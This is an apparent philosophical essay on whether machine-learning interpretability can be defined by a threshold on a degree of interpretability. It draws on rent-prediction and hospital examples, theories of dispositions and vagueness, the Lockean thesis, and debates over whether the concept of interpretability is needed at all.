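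Suppose a landlord estimates the rents of 20 apartments. Fifteen of the estimates are within 50 of the model's predictions, and nine of those are within 20. The degree is then 0.75 with a tolerance of 50 and 0.45 with a tolerance of 20.

For any fixed tolerance, the degrees put all models in a consistent order, and nobody has to decide how many inputs count as much as one knot. But the order can change with the tolerance. For example, one model's predictions might always differ from the landlord's estimates by 30, while another's match them exactly for 60 percent of apartments and differ by 200 for the rest. With a tolerance of 50, the first model has a degree of 1 and the second has a degree of 0.6, but with a tolerance of 20, the first model's degree drops to 0 while the second's stays at 0.6.

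The tolerance is a kind of threshold, but it applies to a difference in rent, which we could already measure. This approach therefore doesn't start with a degree of interpretability.

A more serious problem is that agreeing with a model isn't the same as understanding it. A landlord with a good feel for the market will agree with any accurate model, even an opaque network, and will disagree with a badly fitting formula even if they know it by heart. We could avoid this by asking the landlord what the model will predict instead of what the apartment is worth. The degree would then be much like the scores in experiments where people predict a model's output.

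Pan and Zhang propose a different remedy for when a model's intermediate results are visible. They require each result to match a step in the person's own thinking, to within δ. Ideally, the match would be exact for every input. They concede that such a match is very hard to check, because nobody can list all the ways people think. For example, people may recognize a handwritten 4 by its strokes, or at a glance without noticing any parts.

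In one method, researchers show a user how each part of a network responds to sample images and ask whether the part corresponds to a meaningful concept. They keep the parts the user accepts and retrain the rest. For colored digits, this produced a network with five parts, which responded to red, green, blue, horizontal lines and vertical lines. It was as accurate as an ordinary network of the same size. The user only had to accept or reject each part, not say which of two parts was more meaningful.

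### How fragile is a glass?

Philosophers have built degrees out of conditions in a similar way for dispositions such as fragility, which concern what an object would do in certain circumstances. One glass can be more fragile than another, but fragility is all-or-nothing on the simplest analysis, on which a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone dropped it. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman count this among several problems for such analyses in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008).

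The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains their alternative. We consider all the specific ways of dropping the glass, from different heights, at different angles and onto different surfaces. The glass is fragile if and only if it would break in a suitable proportion of these cases, and more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion. The suitable proportion depends partly on the context.

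In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Barbara Vetter sums up the requirement as "not one, not all, but many". Breaking in one case isn't enough to make an object fragile, because even a sturdy concrete block might break if it landed on a particular corner at the right angle. Requiring it to break in all cases would be too strict, because a crystal glass might survive one odd fall.

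The same seems true of interpretability if we count the cases in which people would correctly predict a model's output. The photo network isn't interpretable if people know only how it labels snow, and the rent formula is still interpretable if a landlord mispredicts the rent for one apartment.

In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter (2013) describes an approach in which we first use all-or-nothing conditions to put objects in order and then set a threshold on that order. For interpretability, this would give a threshold definition in which the degree of interpretability comes from many small conditions.

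The proportion of cases is hard to define, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are infinitely many cases and some may deserve more weight than others. Suppose a landlord can predict the rents a model gives for apartments of up to 60 square meters but not for larger ones. If we spread the cases evenly between 20 and 100 square meters, the proportion is 0.5. If we use the city's actual apartments, and 90 percent of them are 60 square meters or smaller, it is 0.9.

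Chance causes another problem. If a plate has a 99 percent chance of breaking however we drop it, there may be no case in which it definitely *would* break. The proportion of such cases is then zero, although the plate is clearly fragile. Similarly, a landlord who predicts each rent correctly nine times out of ten might not count as able to predict any of them.

Vetter objects to counting the cases in which the landlord would *probably* be right, because the context would then have to set two thresholds, one for "probably" and one for the proportion of cases. Vetter instead describes each case so completely that it has only one outcome. For the landlord, this means counting individual attempts instead of apartments. The proportion is then 0.9, and the context has to set only one threshold.

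Both approaches start with conditions on single cases. Judging a whole model still requires a threshold on the proportion of cases that meet them, so the model's degree still comes before its yes-or-no status, as Räz assumes. But both approaches give reason to doubt his premise that a consistent degree is hard to find. Once someone has fixed the tolerance and the cases, the degree follows by counting, and the hard part is justifying those choices. Barbiero and colleagues come closer to reversing the order, because their conditions apply to whole models and the sizes of the violations then provide degrees, though three instead of one.

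### Starting from the minimum

Baumberger faces the same choice in defining understanding. He finds that some philosophers start from minimal understanding, some from maximal understanding, and some directly from degrees of understanding.

Stephen Grimm starts with the minimum, an "animal" understanding that even young children and higher animals can have. It means reliably grasping how one thing depends on another, and people can improve it until it becomes "reflective".

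Baumberger sees a dilemma for this strategy. If the conditions for minimal understanding leave out some of the respects in which understanding can improve, it is unclear why good understanding isn't just understanding plus something else. Grimm's account runs this risk, because reflective understanding also requires people to put the dependencies into words. If the conditions include every respect in which understanding can improve, they are probably too demanding. We could allow people to understand something without meeting every condition, but then we are starting from degrees instead of conditions.

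The dilemma also applies to interpretability. We might call a model minimally interpretable if people can predict its outputs better than by guessing, which is close to the test Slack and colleagues used. More accurate predictions would then mean a higher degree of interpretability. But this leaves out whether people can state the rule the model follows, which many people who predicted well in the heatmap experiment couldn't do. If we add this ability to the minimum, a model whose outputs people predict almost perfectly may not count as interpretable at all.

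### Starting from the maximum

Khalifa and Kelp instead start with maximal understanding. For Khalifa, people understand something maximally if they know the best explanation of it. *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (Kelp 2017) requires them to know everything about it and to have connected what they know. On both accounts, people understand something better the closer they come to understanding it maximally.

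Kelp holds that context determines how close is close enough. The context sets tasks, and people understand the subject if they know enough to succeed at those tasks, given the necessary skills and favorable conditions. Primary-school teachers discussing a test may therefore say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, though a committee hiring a biology professor would not.

The maximum is easy to describe for the rent formula, since a landlord who knows the starting value and the three weights knows everything about what it does. Measuring how far someone is from the maximum is harder. Kelp's rule ranks two people only when one knows everything relevant that the other does, with all the same connections, and something more. Suppose Ann knows the weights for area and distance, Ben knows only the weight for area, and Cleo knows the weights for area and age. Ann and Cleo both understand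 the formula better than Ben, but the rule doesn't rank Ann and Cleo against each other. Kelp admits that this is far from a complete account of degrees.

However, the maximum gives us a condition without our having to define degrees. The hospital could require its doctors to know exactly what a model does for every patient, and it wouldn't have to rank doctors who know less. This condition would probably be too strict to be useful.

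### Starting from degrees

Wilkenfeld starts from degrees. On this view, how well people understand something depends on how accurately they represent it and on the good inferences they can draw about it. Baumberger also prefers this strategy, and Räz similarly describes four dimensions of interpretability without first defining an interpretable model.

Baumberger's option of setting a separate minimum for each dimension gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a given context without combining the dimensions into a single degree, which is the step Räz finds so hard.

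A reviewer objected that, without weights, Baumberger's account often doesn't determine which of two people understands something better. Baumberger replied that we can use some of our judgments about such comparisons to choose the weights and others to check the result, much as scientists calibrate a model with part of their data and test it with the rest.

To try this for interpretability, we could ask people to compare 50 pairs of models, fit the weights to 30 of their answers, and test them on the other 20. We could also ask for yes-or-no verdicts on 50 single models, use 30 of them to fit the line between yes and no, and test it on the other 20. If the line predicted the remaining verdicts better than the weights predicted the remaining comparisons, that would be some evidence that consistent degrees are harder to find than conditions.

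### Three senses of "harder"

The answer also depends on what "harder" means. If it means that people must settle more comparisons, consistent degrees are harder to find, at least for models from different families.

Conditions are harder to find if "harder" means needing more precision at the boundary. Suppose the hospital can measure a model's degree to within 0.02 and gets 0.79. This is accurate enough for most comparisons with other models, but if the threshold is 0.8, the hospital can't tell whether the model qualifies. A ranking is also uncertain when two models are close, but misordering them usually matters less than wrongly rejecting one. How much precision the hospital needs depends on its candidates. If each scores either below 0.6 or above 0.9, the same models qualify wherever the threshold lies between those values.

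"Harder" can also mean that more of the definition needs justification. If we get conditions from a single degree, we have to justify both the degree and the threshold, so Räz's conclusion holds. A condition that we state directly, without using a degree, may need less justification. For example, the EU's Court of Justice based its standard for explaining automated decisions on people's need to contest mistakes, and it didn't have to rank explanations by how understandable they are.

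## Would a threshold definition be a conceptual analysis?

Suppose a hospital measures a model's degree of interpretability, D, by the share of what-if questions that its doctors answer correctly. Suppose also that everyone accepts this measure and that there is a good reason to set the threshold d at 0.8. A model is then interpretable if and only if it scores at least 0.8. Räz writes that in principle we could get "a conceptual analysis" of interpretability this way.

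A definition can state a necessary and sufficient condition, as this one does, without being a conceptual analysis. Suppose one supplier made every interpretable model in the hospital and none of the others. "Made by that supplier" would then pick out exactly the right models, but it would be a bad analysis because the supplier could start selling opaque networks. The rule's ease of use wouldn't help, since, as Baumberger explains, usefulness doesn't count in favor of a traditional analysis.

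The threshold definition could fail as an analysis in four ways. It could be circular, be incomplete without a context, draw a sharp line where the concept has none, or misclassify models with several parts.

### Circularity

"A person is tall if and only if their height is at least 185 centimeters" is informative, even if it's wrong, because we can measure height without knowing who counts as tall. It would be uninformative to say instead that a person is tall if and only if their degree of tallness is at least 0.8. Likewise, if we define a model as interpretable when it is interpretable to at least degree 0.8, we learn only that any model more interpretable than an interpretable one is interpretable too. The definition tells us more only if we can define degrees of interpretability without using the concept of interpretability. Replacing "interpretable" with "graspable" doesn't help, since,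 as Räz warns, we would then have to explain grasping.

The hospital's measure seems to pass, because a computer can check the answer to a question such as "Would the model still recommend surgery if the patient were ten years older?" But the rules for running the test can reintroduce the concept. The hospital will reasonably ignore answers from doctors who were exhausted or never looked at the model. If it also ignores doctors who "haven't properly understood the model", nearly every model will get a high score, and the definition will be circular again. To avoid this, the rules have to exclude doctors based on things like hours of sleep or minutes of study.

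Defining interpretability by a weighted score of inputs, knots and interactions isn't circular either, even if we choose the weights by asking people which models they find more interpretable. We use the concept of interpretability to choose the weights, but the definition itself doesn't include it. Similarly, someone might choose mercury for a thermometer because it rises when things feel warmer, and the thermometer would still measure temperature without anyone feeling anything.

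But removing the concept makes counterexamples easier to find. Doctors could memorize the answers to a thousand questions about a deep network and score 100 percent. The hospital can prevent this by asking new questions. Baumberger points out that science exams should likewise test whether students can apply a theory to new examples, not just remember old ones. He adds that most novices who solve numerical problems almost as well as their teachers fail at qualitative ones, such as predicting how a result would change if part of the theory were different. A test that asked doctors only to calculate outputs would therefore overestimate how well they understand a model.

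The hospital can also add qualitative questions without using the word "interpretable", so the definition need not be circular. However, it may need many revisions before D matches understanding in every possible case.

### Context

A bank that lost $400 whenever an officer misjudged its loan model needed a threshold of 0.95, while 0.5 was enough for a film service. If both thresholds are right, no single d defines "interpretable", and we have only a schema with empty places:

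**M is interpretable in context c if and only if D(M, P, T) ≥ d**

The context has to supply the people P, the task T and the threshold d. Until it does, the schema doesn't classify any models.

The context may also affect how we calculate D. In Baumberger's account of understanding, someone who needs reliable projections of regional climate change should accept a model that is harder to use if it resembles the real climate more closely. In a classroom, being able to use the model often matters more than a close resemblance. If the dimensions of interpretability behave similarly, their weights will vary with context. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), likewise treats interpretability as specific to a domain.

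One reply is that "interpretable" is shorthand for "interpretable for these people and this purpose", and that we can analyze this fuller concept. The word "legal" works the same way. Driving on the left is legal in Britain and illegal in France, but "legal" still has a definition that covers every country, roughly "permitted by the law of the place".

But with "legal", we can find the standard for a given place by looking up the law. For "interpretable", we would need an equally general rule for finding the threshold in a given context. The bank's cost formula is such a rule, but under it, a model that nobody understands sometimes counts as interpretable. If the rule is only that d should be as high as the context requires, the definition amounts to "a model is interpretable if and only if people understand it well enough", which is probably true but which we already knew.

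Another worry is that interpretability becomes arbitrary if it depends on context. Räz answers a similar worry about explanations by separating harmless context dependence from a radical kind. Context dependence is harmless if the context only helps settle what someone is asking, and radical if it also settles what counts as a good answer, which could then depend on the asker's mood. Suppose a rejected loan applicant asks which small changes would have reversed the decision. The context may affect what counts as a small change, but whether an answer is good still depends on where the model's decisions switch from no to yes.

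The schema is harmless if the hospital chooses the people, the questions and the threshold before it tests a model, because the doctors' scores are then matters of fact. It would be radical if a supplier could choose the threshold after seeing its model score 0.79. Beisbart and Räz similarly hold that people may weigh aspects of interpretability differently, but that whether a model does well on a particular aspect is an objective question.

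The reply therefore succeeds for one context at a time. The hospital can have an exact and objective concept of what is interpretable for its doctors, and the bank can have another for its loan officers. These concepts share only the schema, so the reply does not provide an analysis of interpretability in general.

### Vagueness

Now take the four-leaf rent tree and split one leaf at a time, without any pattern, until it has 4,000 leaves. The resulting trees give us a version of the ancient sorites paradox, which originally concerned heaps of sand:

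1. The tree with four leaves is interpretable.
2. If a tree in the series is interpretable, so is the next one, which has just one more leaf.
3. Therefore, the tree with 4,000 leaves is interpretable.

The premises seem true, but applying the second one 3,996 times leads to a false conclusion. A threshold definition makes the second premise false. Suppose the doctors' score falls steadily as the tree grows and goes from 0.801 at 40 leaves to 0.799 at 41. With a threshold of 0.8, the tree with 40 leaves is interpretable and the tree with 41 is not.

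Hardly anyone who uses the word "interpretable" would put the cutoff exactly at the definition's threshold. Whether this refutes the definition as a conceptual analysis depends on what vagueness is, and philosophers have three main theories of it.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On their view, the way people use "interpretable" determines the largest interpretable tree, perhaps one with 40 leaves. If people had used the word slightly differently, the limit might have been 42. Our judgments are too coarse to detect such a small shift, so even a correct guess about the boundary wouldn't be knowledge. If epistemicists are right, a threshold definition could be exactly correct, but nobody could know which value of d makes it so. Most people find it hard to believe that ordinary usage determines an exact number of leaves.

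Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, think instead that usage allows several boundaries. Suppose we could acceptably draw the line anywhere from 20 to 100 leaves. A statement is true if it is true wherever in that range we draw the line, false if it is false wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. The tree with ten leaves is interpretable, the one with 200 isn't, and it is neither true nor false that the one with 50 is. It is still true that *some* tree is the last interpretable one, because that holds for every acceptable line, even though it isn't true of any particular tree. By the same reasoning, it may be true that some d separates the interpretable models from the others, even though "d is 0.8" is neither true nor false. The hospital's definition would then be one of several acceptable ways to sharpen the concept, and an analysis shouldn't choose among them. Critics reply that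 the range from 20 to 100 itself has sharp edges, which are as hard to believe in as a sharp boundary at 40.

Degree theorists hold that truth itself comes in degrees. On this view, "this tree is interpretable" might be completely true up to 20 leaves, lose 1/80 of its truth with each additional leaf, and be completely false from 100 leaves on. A common rule sets the truth of an "if … then" sentence at 1 minus any truth lost from its first half to its second. Each step of the second premise is then at least 0.9875 true, which is why we accept it, but 80 small losses add up to a false conclusion.

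This fits well with Räz's preference for degrees, and it makes the threshold look unnecessary, since "interpretable" no longer has to be simply true or false of a model. But for the tree with 60 leaves, "interpretable" and "not interpretable" are oddly both true to degree 0.5, and by the usual rules the contradiction "it is interpretable and it isn't" is then half true, when it should be plainly false.

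A simpler way to defend the threshold definition is to let d be vague. "Bachelor" is vague because it's unclear exactly when a boy becomes a man, and "unmarried man" is a good analysis partly because it is vague in the same cases. If "interpretable" is vague, then an analysis with a sharp threshold is too precise, and one that requires people to understand the model "well enough" could match the concept perfectly.

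Stricter versions of the classical theory don't allow vague terms in an analysis, but that seems a bad requirement for vague concepts. Räz's proposal uses a fixed degree so that it yields definite verdicts. A vague d could describe the concept correctly, but in practice the hospital still couldn't decide about the model that scored 0.79. A sharp threshold would settle that case but would probably misdescribe the concept.

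### Parts and wholes

Philosophers have long discussed a similar definition of belief. According to the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe something if and only if it is rational to have at least some threshold degree of confidence in it. The thesis has two well-known problems, which may also affect a threshold definition of interpretability.

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg presented in 1961, concerns a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. If the threshold for rational belief is a probability of 0.99, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, since the probability of that is 0.999. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which we know is false.

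In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), an author believes every statement in their book but admits in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. If the book has 300 statements, each independently true with probability 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.05.

In both cases, each belief passes the threshold but their combination doesn't. The same can happen with a model. Suppose it has ten parts, and doctors have a 0.95 chance of correctly predicting what each part will do, independently of the others. Their chance of predicting all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.9, every part is interpretable but the whole is not. To reach 0.9 for the whole, the doctors would need a chance of about 0.99 for each of the ten parts, or about 0.999 for each part if there were a hundred.

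This is a serious problem for belief, because it seems that anyone who rationally believes two things should also believe that both are true. Some defenders of the Lockean thesis give up this principle. Raising the threshold to 1 would preserve it, but then we could rationally believe very little.

No such principle holds for interpretability. Anyone can understand each check in a tree with four thousand irregular leaves, but nobody concludes that people can understand the whole tree. Under the threshold definition, the parts can be interpretable when the whole is not. This matches how we use the word, which is, if anything, a point in the definition's favor.

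The comparison with belief also fails in the other direction. Two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone, but people can understand a whole better than its parts. For example, people might be able to predict how a language model ranks posts by how political they are without being able to say what any single unit in the model does.

How interpretable the parts are doesn't even determine how interpretable the whole is. The doctors get everything right 95 percent of the time if their mistakes about the ten parts always occur in the same cases, but only 50 percent of the time if no two mistakes occur in the same case. The hospital therefore can't approve a model by approving its parts.

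Approving each of a model's predictions separately is not enough to approve the model. Suppose the doctors have an independent probability of 0.99 of knowing what the model will recommend for each patient. That is above the threshold for each patient, but over a thousand patients they will almost certainly be wrong about at least one. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a single surprise can do.

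### How to show that a definition fits

Even a definition that passed all four tests might be the wrong one. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, discuss how to show that a formal notion captures an intuitive one. Strict proof is impossible because the intuitive notion isn't part of any formal system, but they describe two kinds of argument that come close to proof.

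One sign that a definition captures an intuitive idea is convergence, where several people try to define the same idea and their definitions turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, logicians defined what it means for a function to be computable in terms of Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions. These definitions look very different, but mathematicians proved that they pick out the same functions. This is strong evidence that all of them captured the intuitive idea of computability.

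The other is derivation, in which we list properties that any acceptable definition must have, then prove that only one definition has them all. Bordt and colleagues give the example of Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability if they meet certain requirements. Arguments like this can support the degrees of belief in the Lockean thesis, but not its threshold.

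Measures of interpretability have so far diverged. The apartment-price experiments suggest that a definition based on how well people can predict a model's output would classify some models differently from one based on how well people can spot its errors. Bordt and colleagues find the same problem with methods that score how important each input was to a prediction. The scores differ so much that the methods can't all be formalizing the same intuitive idea.

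Attempts to derive a measure of interpretability have been no more successful. No ranking of models meets all of Arrow's conditions, and relaxing them allows many rankings. Nobody has an argument that singles out one measure, like the argument mathematicians have for computability.

### The definition as an explication

The threshold definition works better as an explication. If it classifies a case in a surprising way, we can then either revise the definition or accept the result, as astronomers did when their definition of "planet" excluded Pluto.

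Suppose the doctors correctly predict what a large language model will do with 90 percent of referral letters, because the model sorts letters by urgency much as they would. The model is then interpretable by the hospital's definition, a result many computer scientists would consider absurd. The hospital should then ask what the definition is for. If the purpose is to ensure that recommendations rarely surprise doctors, it can accept the result. If doctors must also be able to trace a mistake to its cause, the hospital should change how it measures D.

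Baumberger makes a similar choice about understanding. He wants a concept that makes sense of science, so he is willing to exclude animals that don't meet his conditions, even though many people would say that some animals understand things.

This freedom has limits. If the hospital called a model interpretable whenever its supplier had filled in the right form, the rule would be exact and easy to apply, but it would have nothing to do with understanding. Baumberger rejects purely stipulative definitions for this reason.

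Context and vagueness are much less of a problem for an explication. It only has to serve its stated purpose, so the hospital can fill in the schema for its own doctors and ignore the film service. A sharp line between 40 and 41 leaves is an advantage, as long as nobody claims that it comes from the word's ordinary meaning. Circularity would still be a defect, because a circular rule isn't exact.

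It is less clear that the threshold makes the explication fruitful in Carnap's sense, meaning useful for stating general laws. Suppose researchers discover that doctors catch more errors in models with higher scores. They can state this law with D alone, and they lose information if they replace the scores with "interpretable" and "not interpretable". The threshold would help state a law only if something changed abruptly at d. Otherwise, it is useful for decisions in which the hospital has to say yes or no.

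### Different standards, like different proofs

Räz thinks that interpretability takes different forms in different models, and he recommends neither a conceptual analysis nor a single degree of interpretability. Unlike Lipton, he doesn't think this variety makes interpretability ill-defined. We understand a linear formula through its weights and a decision tree through its branches, but in each case we can say clearly what we understand.

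He compares this to mathematical proof. Mathematicians prove some theorems by contradiction, others by induction and others by calculation. No method works for every theorem, but the criteria for an acceptable proof are clear, and it is comparatively easy to check whether a proof meets them.

The comparison with proof is helpful, but it may support a conclusion Räz doesn't want. Methods of proof differ, but they share one standard, that each step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps. Logicians have turned this standard into exact necessary and sufficient conditions for a formal proof. If interpretability were like proof, we would expect its different methods to share a standard too, and a conceptual analysis might be possible after all.

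Räz could reply that mathematicians recognized good proofs for more than two thousand years before logicians defined formal proof, and that they still judge most proofs without translating them into a formal system. People can therefore judge particular cases clearly long before they have a general definition. But mathematicians mostly agree about which proofs are valid, whereas sensible people disagree about whether the rent formula is more interpretable than the rent tree.

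In his later work on explanation, Räz says a successful pluralism would have a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation and, for each request, a limited set of acceptable answers. A rejected applicant might ask what would have changed the decision, an auditor might ask how the model treats everyone, and a researcher might ask why it works on new data. Räz acknowledges that nobody has identified these sets yet.

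This kind of pluralism allows thresholds, since each request could have its own measure and cutoff. A supplier could then truthfully advertise a model as interpretable even if the model passed only the easiest test, so the hospital would have to ask which request the model satisfies.

### Doing without the concept

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that we should usually talk about something other than interpretability, partly because nobody has an adequate account of what "interpretable" means for an algorithm. Without one, Krishnan says, nobody can check whether a technical property is a correct formal definition of the term. The threshold definition has this problem too, because a precise D and d don't help if we can't say what they are supposed to match.

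Krishnan also argues that people usually want a model to be interpretable for some further purpose, such as justifying its decisions or making sure that it doesn't discriminate. Krishnan thinks that by demanding interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook other solutions.

Suppose the hospital worries that a network misses skin cancers in patients with dark skin. The hospital can measure the error rate for each group of patients, discover that the training photos included few people with dark skin, add more photos of them and retrain the network. This may solve the problem without anyone understanding the network any better.

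Understanding how a network works may not give people what they want. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary that shares its title with Krishnan's paper, Pedeferri (2021) compares giving a causal account of a network's output to a person describing how their neurons are firing when asked for a reason for an answer. The description could be perfectly accurate and still not justify the answer.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to medicine. Grote treats opacity as a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working reliably on new patients or doctors and machines from making good decisions together. The remedies Grote considers include building interpretable models and reliabilism, which roughly means trusting a model because of evidence that it is reliable.

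Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick, because interpretability may be valuable in itself and because it may be a useful means to many ends, as money is.

The appeal to intrinsic value is the weaker reply, and they say only that interpretability *may* have such value. Even if understanding is among the ultimate goals of science, they point out that scientists want to understand phenomena worth studying, not just any phenomenon. Most people would see little value in understanding a landlord's rent model if doing so had no practical benefit.

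The comparison with money is more convincing. People save money rather than pursue only food and housing directly, partly because they don't know what they will need. Likewise, the hospital can compare error rates only for groups it has thought of. A doctor who understands the model might notice that it relies on the rulers dermatologists often place next to suspicious moles, even if nobody had thought to test for this.

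But money is useful for many things because people can exchange it for almost anything, and understanding isn't always as flexible. Knowing what a model does may help a doctor predict its behavior without helping an auditor find out whether it is fair. Beisbart and Räz recommend that philosophers describe more precisely which ends interpretability serves and how those ends are related.

Krishnan's position is also more moderate than the paper's title suggests. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that the paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning the concept. The hospital can follow the advice where it has a definite goal, for instance by limiting the difference between the error rates for light and dark skin, and still value understanding as protection against problems it hasn't foreseen.

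But if interpretability is like money, that is a reason to want more of it, not to look for a threshold. People can earn money, save it and compare how much they have without necessary and sufficient conditions for being rich. A tax office that charges the rich a higher rate needs a cutoff, but it can choose one without claiming to have analyzed the word "rich".
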